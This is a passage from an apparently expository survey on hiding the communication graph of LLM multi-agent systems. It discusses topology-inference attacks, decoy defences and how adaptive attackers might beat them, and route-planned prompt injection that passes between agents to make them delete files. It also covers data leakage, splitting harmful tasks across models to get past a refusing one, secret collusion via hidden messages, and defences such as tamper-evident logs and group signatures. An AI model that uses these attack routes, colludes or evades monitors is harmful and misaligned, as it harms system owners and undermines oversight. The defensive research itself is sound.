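The Negotiator may also have to send fake messages, which is a serious problem for Illusion. The sending agent writes the message itself, following the template, so the attacker can read the instructions and work out that the link is fake. The template may also include messages the receiver has already received. If the Negotiator had a fake link to Payment, Illusion could show it the messages Legal sent to Payment. The attacker would then learn of the real link between Legal and Payment without asking any agent.

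The owner can't solve this by giving fake links only to trustworthy agents, because nobody knows in advance which agent an attacker will compromise. A separate program, such as a broker, could write the fake messages instead. No agent would then see the templates, but the broker would know both the real graph and the fake links.

### Attackers who know about the defence

MIRAGE's main experiments do not test an attacker who adapts to it. Besides ignoring the texts, such an attacker could compare many answers, because the published procedure chooses a decoy for each query. With a minimum ρ of 0.6, 6,761 of the 9,765 possible graphs qualify as decoys for the one-way purchasing system. If MIRAGE picked among them with equal probability each time, the five real links that it can hide would appear in 46% of decoys on average, and the nine false links in 59%. With enough answers, the attacker could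 look for links that appear unusually rarely. Keeping one decoy for all queries would prevent this.

Cheung and colleagues tested attackers who know that some messages may be fake and try to remove them before running the Communication Inference Attack. One attacker knew how many messages were fake and discarded those least related to the task. Another asked a language model to find the fakes. Their F1 scores for spotting fake messages were 0.53 and 0.39, respectively. Both also discarded so many real messages that the attack's own F1 score fell from 0.63 to about 0.50.

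These attackers knew that a defence was in use but not how it produced its messages. An attacker who had read the paper would know that a fake message only repeats its sender's earlier work. They could look for two messages from the same agent that have the same content in different words, or check whether removing a message makes the receiver's reply harder to explain. Cheung and colleagues leave stronger adaptive attackers to future work.

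The Negotiator can also run experiments that someone with only a copied transcript can't. It could put a slightly different delivery date in each message it sends and see which ones come back through Legal or the Planner. Illusion picks fake messages that barely affect their receivers, so dates sent over fake links should come back less often. Replacing free text with forms would give the attacker fewer places to put such a marker, but the forms would still need a field for the delivery date because the Negotiator has to be able to propose one.

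## What concealing the structure gains and what it costs

Brokers, codenames and decoy graphs all make a system slower, more expensive or less accurate, so an owner needs a good reason to use them. The argument for secrecy depends on three claims: that an attacker can infer the graph, that knowing the graph makes further attacks more successful, and that hiding it removes that advantage.

Experiments by Xiong and colleagues, among others, support the claim about inference, though less strongly than their best scores suggest. The other two claims have less evidence. Cheung and colleagues say that an exposed graph helps attackers target critical agents, but the two papers they cite for this are ones they also list as attacks that infer the graph.

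### What a known graph adds to an attack

The route-planning attack mentioned earlier comes from a December 2025 study. The attacker plants instructions in a web page or code repository that one exposed agent reads. The instructions must then reach another agent that can browse the web or run commands. The attack first maps the graph, then estimates how well the instructions would survive each route and picks the best one.

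The researchers tested three agent frameworks, five shapes of graph and three models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The attack succeeded in 40% to 78% of attempts, depending on the combination. That range alone doesn't show what the graph contributed, but the researchers also repeated the attack with randomly chosen routes. These are the averages over frameworks and models:

| Shape | Harmless instruction: planned / random route | Harmful instruction: planned / random route |
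|---|---|---|
| Star | 67% / 21% | 61% / 8% |
| Tree | 65% / 23% | 57% / 5% |
| Ring | 61% / 18% | 53% / 6% |
| Chain | 59% / 18% | 49% / 5% |
| Mesh (many redundant links) | 55% / 17% | 48% / 5% |

A harmless instruction might send an agent to an irrelevant website, and a harmful one might tell it to delete files. Planning roughly tripled the success rate of harmless instructions and raised that of harmful ones ninefold.

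The chain results make this comparison hard to interpret. A chain has only one route between any two agents, so a random choice among its real routes would always pick the planned one. Yet success with harmless instructions fell from 59% to 18%. Either the random routes included links that don't exist, or the two versions of the attack differed in some other way.

A sensible attacker without the graph could also tell every agent to pass the instructions to all its neighbours, instead of guessing one route. The researchers used this kind of flooding to measure how closely the text reaching each agent resembled the original. At the seventh agent, the similarity was 0.90 in the chain and the ring, 0.22 in the star and 0 in the tree. They didn't measure how often agents obeyed the flooded instructions, but knowing the graph may help an attacker much less in a chain, where the text can only go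 one way, than in a tree.

The study also reports 85% success across 20 scenarios in two real applications. One of the applications, TradingAgents, has public code, so anyone can look up its graph. In one scenario, text planted in a news item passes through the analysts' normal work and influences the final decision to buy or sell. This attack may require little knowledge of the graph, because the system is designed to carry news to that decision.

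### How shape and position affect leaks

An attacker's position can matter even if the attacker never plans a route. Liu, Cao and colleagues measured this in *Topology Matters* (2025) with MAMA, a test of how private data spreads among agents. One agent receives a private document, such as an adoption certificate. A hostile agent asks for information as if the group's task required it, and the others cooperate normally. Each agent sees its neighbours' replies for up to ten rounds.

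The documents contain 104 invented private details. The score is the share of them that appears in the hostile agent's final output or that another model can infer from it. With six agents, the averages were:

| Shape | Links | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 15 | 25.3% | 18.7% | 4.5% | 4.3% |
| Star with a ring around it | 10 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 2.6% | 3.2% |
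| Star | 5 | 23.2% | 16.4% | 2.2% | 4.1% |
| Ring | 6 | 17.0% | 12.8% | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| Tree | 5 | 15.1% | 12.4% | 2.4% | 5.3% |
| Chain | 5 | 13.0% | 11.5% | 2.2% | 4.1% |

With Llama and DeepSeek, the complete graph leaked the most and the chain the least. The GPT-4o models leaked much less, with no clear order among the structures, and GPT-4o mini leaked the most in the tree.

Much of the difference between shapes comes from how far agents are from the attacker. In the chain of Llama agents, the attacker obtained on average 25% of the details from a neighbour, 12% from an agent two links away, 5% from three links away and 1% from the far end. Neighbours in the complete graph also leaked about 25%. The shape therefore seems to matter mostly because it determines how many agents are close to the attacker.

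The published averages give every type of position equal weight, although some types are more common. In a star of six agents, only a third of the possible pairs include the centre. If every pair of agents is equally likely to be the attacker and its target, Llama's figure for the star falls from 23% to 18% and its figure for the ring rises from 17% to 19%, which puts the ring above the star.

MAMA varies the graph itself but not what the attacker knows about it, and hiding a graph doesn't make any route longer. But the results show roughly how much knowing the graph helps an attacker who can choose which agent to compromise. With Llama agents in a chain, compromising a neighbour of the agent with the document yields 25% of the details, compared with 13% for an agent chosen at random. In a complete graph, the choice makes no difference.

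### Whether hiding the graph removes the advantage

Nobody appears to have run a graph-guided attack against a system that hides its graph. The tests of the decoy defences MIRAGE and Illusion did not include a follow-up attack. A lower inference score doesn't guarantee that a later attack will fail, because the attacker may need only one correct route. Illusion hides no real links, so the best route remains available to an attacker who can tolerate a few failed attempts.

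### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key is secret. Kerckhoffs's principle suggests that the purchasing company should assume the attacker has the graph, and ask whether Payment would still refuse a fraudulent order. Spending limits and a check that Legal approved the contract would work whether or not the attacker has it. The measures that Liu and colleagues recommend would too, such as using fewer links and keeping sensitive agents far from exposed ones.

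The graph also makes a poor key because it has few possible values and is hard to change. The ten pairs hidden from the Negotiator contain at most 10 bits of information, or about 1.6 bits if the attacker has narrowed the graphs down to three, while a 128-bit encryption key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. An encryption key can also be replaced in seconds, whereas the company would have to reorganise its work to change the graph. Codenames fit the principle better, since the company can draw new random ones at any time.

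Defenders of secrecy can reply that it raises the attacker's costs without being the only defence. How much it helps depends on monitoring. Suppose the attacker needs to reach one particular agent among five that it can't tell apart, and tries them one at a time. A monitor has the same chance of catching each attempt, and the attack ends when it does:

| Chance of catching each attempt | Success if the attacker knows the right agent | Success if it has to search |
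|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 90% | 74% |
| 50% | 50% | 19% |

Hiding the system's structure reduces the attacker's chances by more than half when monitoring is good, but only slows the attacker down when there is no monitoring. An owner who weakens monitoring to hide the structure may therefore lose most of the benefit of hiding it.

### The graph as property

*Concealing LLM-Based Multi-Agent Topology via Phantom Structure Injection* describes the graph as intellectual property, as do Cheung and colleagues. Automatic design methods such as G-Designer give this some support, since few people would build tools to search for good graphs if any graph worked well enough.

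But many systems use a common shape, and a competitor can run the same design tools. There are only 112 ways to connect six agents into one network if their roles don't matter, so a competitor could test them all. Much of a system's value probably lies in its instructions, tools and data, which MASLeak also targets.

Researchers could measure the value of the graph itself by giving two teams the same agents, letting only one team copy the original graph, and comparing the results. No such experiment seems to exist. An owner may still have a legal reason to keep the graph secret, because trade-secret law in many countries protects information only if it has commercial value because it is secret and the owner has taken reasonable steps to protect it.

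### Tracing harm back to an agent

Hiding agents from one another can also protect the compromised one. If Payment sends money to a fraudulent account, an investigator has to find out which agent supplied the account number. The investigator needs a record of who sent each message and a way to connect one agent's messages over time. Fresh identifiers and deniable messages remove this evidence.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warn that blame is hard to assign when several agents contribute to an attack, because each contribution can look harmless. They describe an experiment by Jones and colleagues that split the writing of vulnerable code between a capable model that refused harmful requests and a weaker model with fewer limits. Together the models succeeded 43% of the time, but each succeeded less than 3% of the time alone. An investigator who sees only one agent's messages could easily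 miss such an attack.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues point out that persistent identities carry a risk, because agents with public keys can also use those keys to authenticate each other in hidden messages, which makes secret collusion harder to disrupt.

Some defences need the graph. One in the December 2025 study compares what an exposed agent reports with what the web page shows. If the two disagree, the system lowers its trust in that agent and in others it may have influenced through the graph. The system can then stop agents with low trust from changing files, reading sensitive data or contacting others. In tests on one framework with GPT-4o, this defence blocked 94.8% of attacks, on average within about a second.

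For this to work, someone has to know the graph, but the agents don't need to. Isolating an agent can still reveal some of the structure. If Legal stops answering moments after the Researcher reads a poisoned page, the attacker who planted the page can infer that a short route connects the two agents.

### Records that the agents cannot read

The simplest way to combine secrecy with accountability is to keep the records outside the agents. A gateway, which could be the broker, logs the true sender, receiver, time and text of every message. Agents see only codenames, but an authorised auditor can read the log.

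To make later changes detectable, the gateway gives each entry a fingerprint that also depends on the previous one:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), entry_i)

H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short string that changes unpredictably if the text changes. Altering one entry therefore changes every later fingerprint. The gateway could hide an alteration by recalculating them all, so it must regularly send the latest fingerprint to someone outside its control.

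The fingerprints don't reveal whether the gateway left a message out in the first place. Agents can check this if they get a signed receipt for each message they send, but the receipts shouldn't be numbered in sequence. If the Negotiator's receipts are numbered 412 and 431, an attacker knows that 18 other messages passed through the gateway in between.

### Pseudonyms that several parties can open together

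If one auditor can read the whole log, an attacker who compromises that auditor gets the entire graph and its history. The owner can reduce this risk by encrypting the senders' identities and dividing the key among three holders, such as the security team, the finance department and an outside firm, so that any two together, but none alone, can identify the sender behind a pseudonym.

Secret sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, can do this with a straight line. Suppose the key is 7. The owner picks a random slope, say 3, and gives the holders the values of 7 + 3*x* at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two of these points determine the line, and the line's value at *x* = 0 is the key. One point alone leaves every key possible. (Real systems calculate modulo a large prime, and the holders can decrypt an identity without ever putting the key together.)

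If the gateway attaches the encrypted identities, investigators have to trust it to attach the right ones. Group signatures, which David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced in 1991, avoid this. An issuer gives each agent a credential for signing messages. The recipient can check that a member of the group signed, but not which member. In many designs, the signature contains the signer's encrypted identity and a proof that it matches the credential, so the Negotiator can't sign as Legal.

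| Design | Whose honesty it depends on | What a compromised auditor reveals |
|---|---|---|
| log that one auditor can read | the gateway and the auditor | the whole graph and its history |
| encrypted identities, any two of three holders can open them | the gateway and at least two holders | nothing if one holder is compromised, everything if two are |
| group signatures, any two of three holders can open them | the issuer and at least two holders | the same |

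With group signatures, the gateway can verify a message without identifying its signer. It can still identify the machine that sent the message unless the agents also use anonymous transport.

If each holder has an independent 5% chance of being compromised, relying on a single auditor carries a 5% risk of exposing the graph. Requiring two of three holders to cooperate lowers that risk to 0.7%. Requiring all three lowers it to about 0.01%, but then any one of them can block an investigation by refusing.

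The holders may not be independent, though. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues stress that attackers can also target the agents that supervise others. If all three holders use the same language model to read the log, one instruction hidden in the Negotiator's messages could mislead all of them. A compromised auditor could also accuse the wrong agent. Some group signature schemes prevent this by requiring the holders to prove that they decrypted the identity correctly.

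Opening individual pseudonyms works best for investigations after something has gone wrong. A defence that constantly uses the graph to track trust would have to open the pseudonyms on every message, so whoever runs it would again hold the whole graph.

### A fraud that Legal fails to notice

Suppose the compromised Negotiator adds a 40% deposit to a contract, payable to the attacker's account, and tells Legal that the Planner has agreed. If the agents use their real names, Legal can ask the Planner directly, and the fraud fails when the Planner replies that it did not agree.

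With the broker's separate names, Legal instead reads that "K7" has agreed, and can't tell that K7 is the Planner, which Legal knows as R2. If Legal accepts the claim, the contract goes to Payment. The Auditor checks payments only after they are made, so the company discovers the fraud when the money has gone. Data can leak just as quickly. In MAMA, most of the leakage happened within the first three rounds.

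Giving an agent a different name with each recipient also divides the evidence against it. The Planner may notice that D4 reports strange prices, and Legal may notice that M9 proposes strange terms. Neither knows that D4 and M9 are both the Negotiator, so each has only one reason for suspicion. The broker could solve this by counting all complaints about the same sender together, whatever name they were made under.

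To expose the false approval, the broker could forward Legal's question to the agent that M9 calls K7 and return only "yes" or "no". But if Legal had mentioned R2, the Negotiator could use this service to ask R2 about a detail that it had shared only with K7. A "yes" would suggest that R2 and K7 are the same agent, and so reveal the link between the Planner and Legal. A safer solution is for the Planner to send its approvals to the broker, which attaches them to the drafts that need them. Legal could then reject any draft that arrives without an approval, and wouldn't need to know who K7 is.
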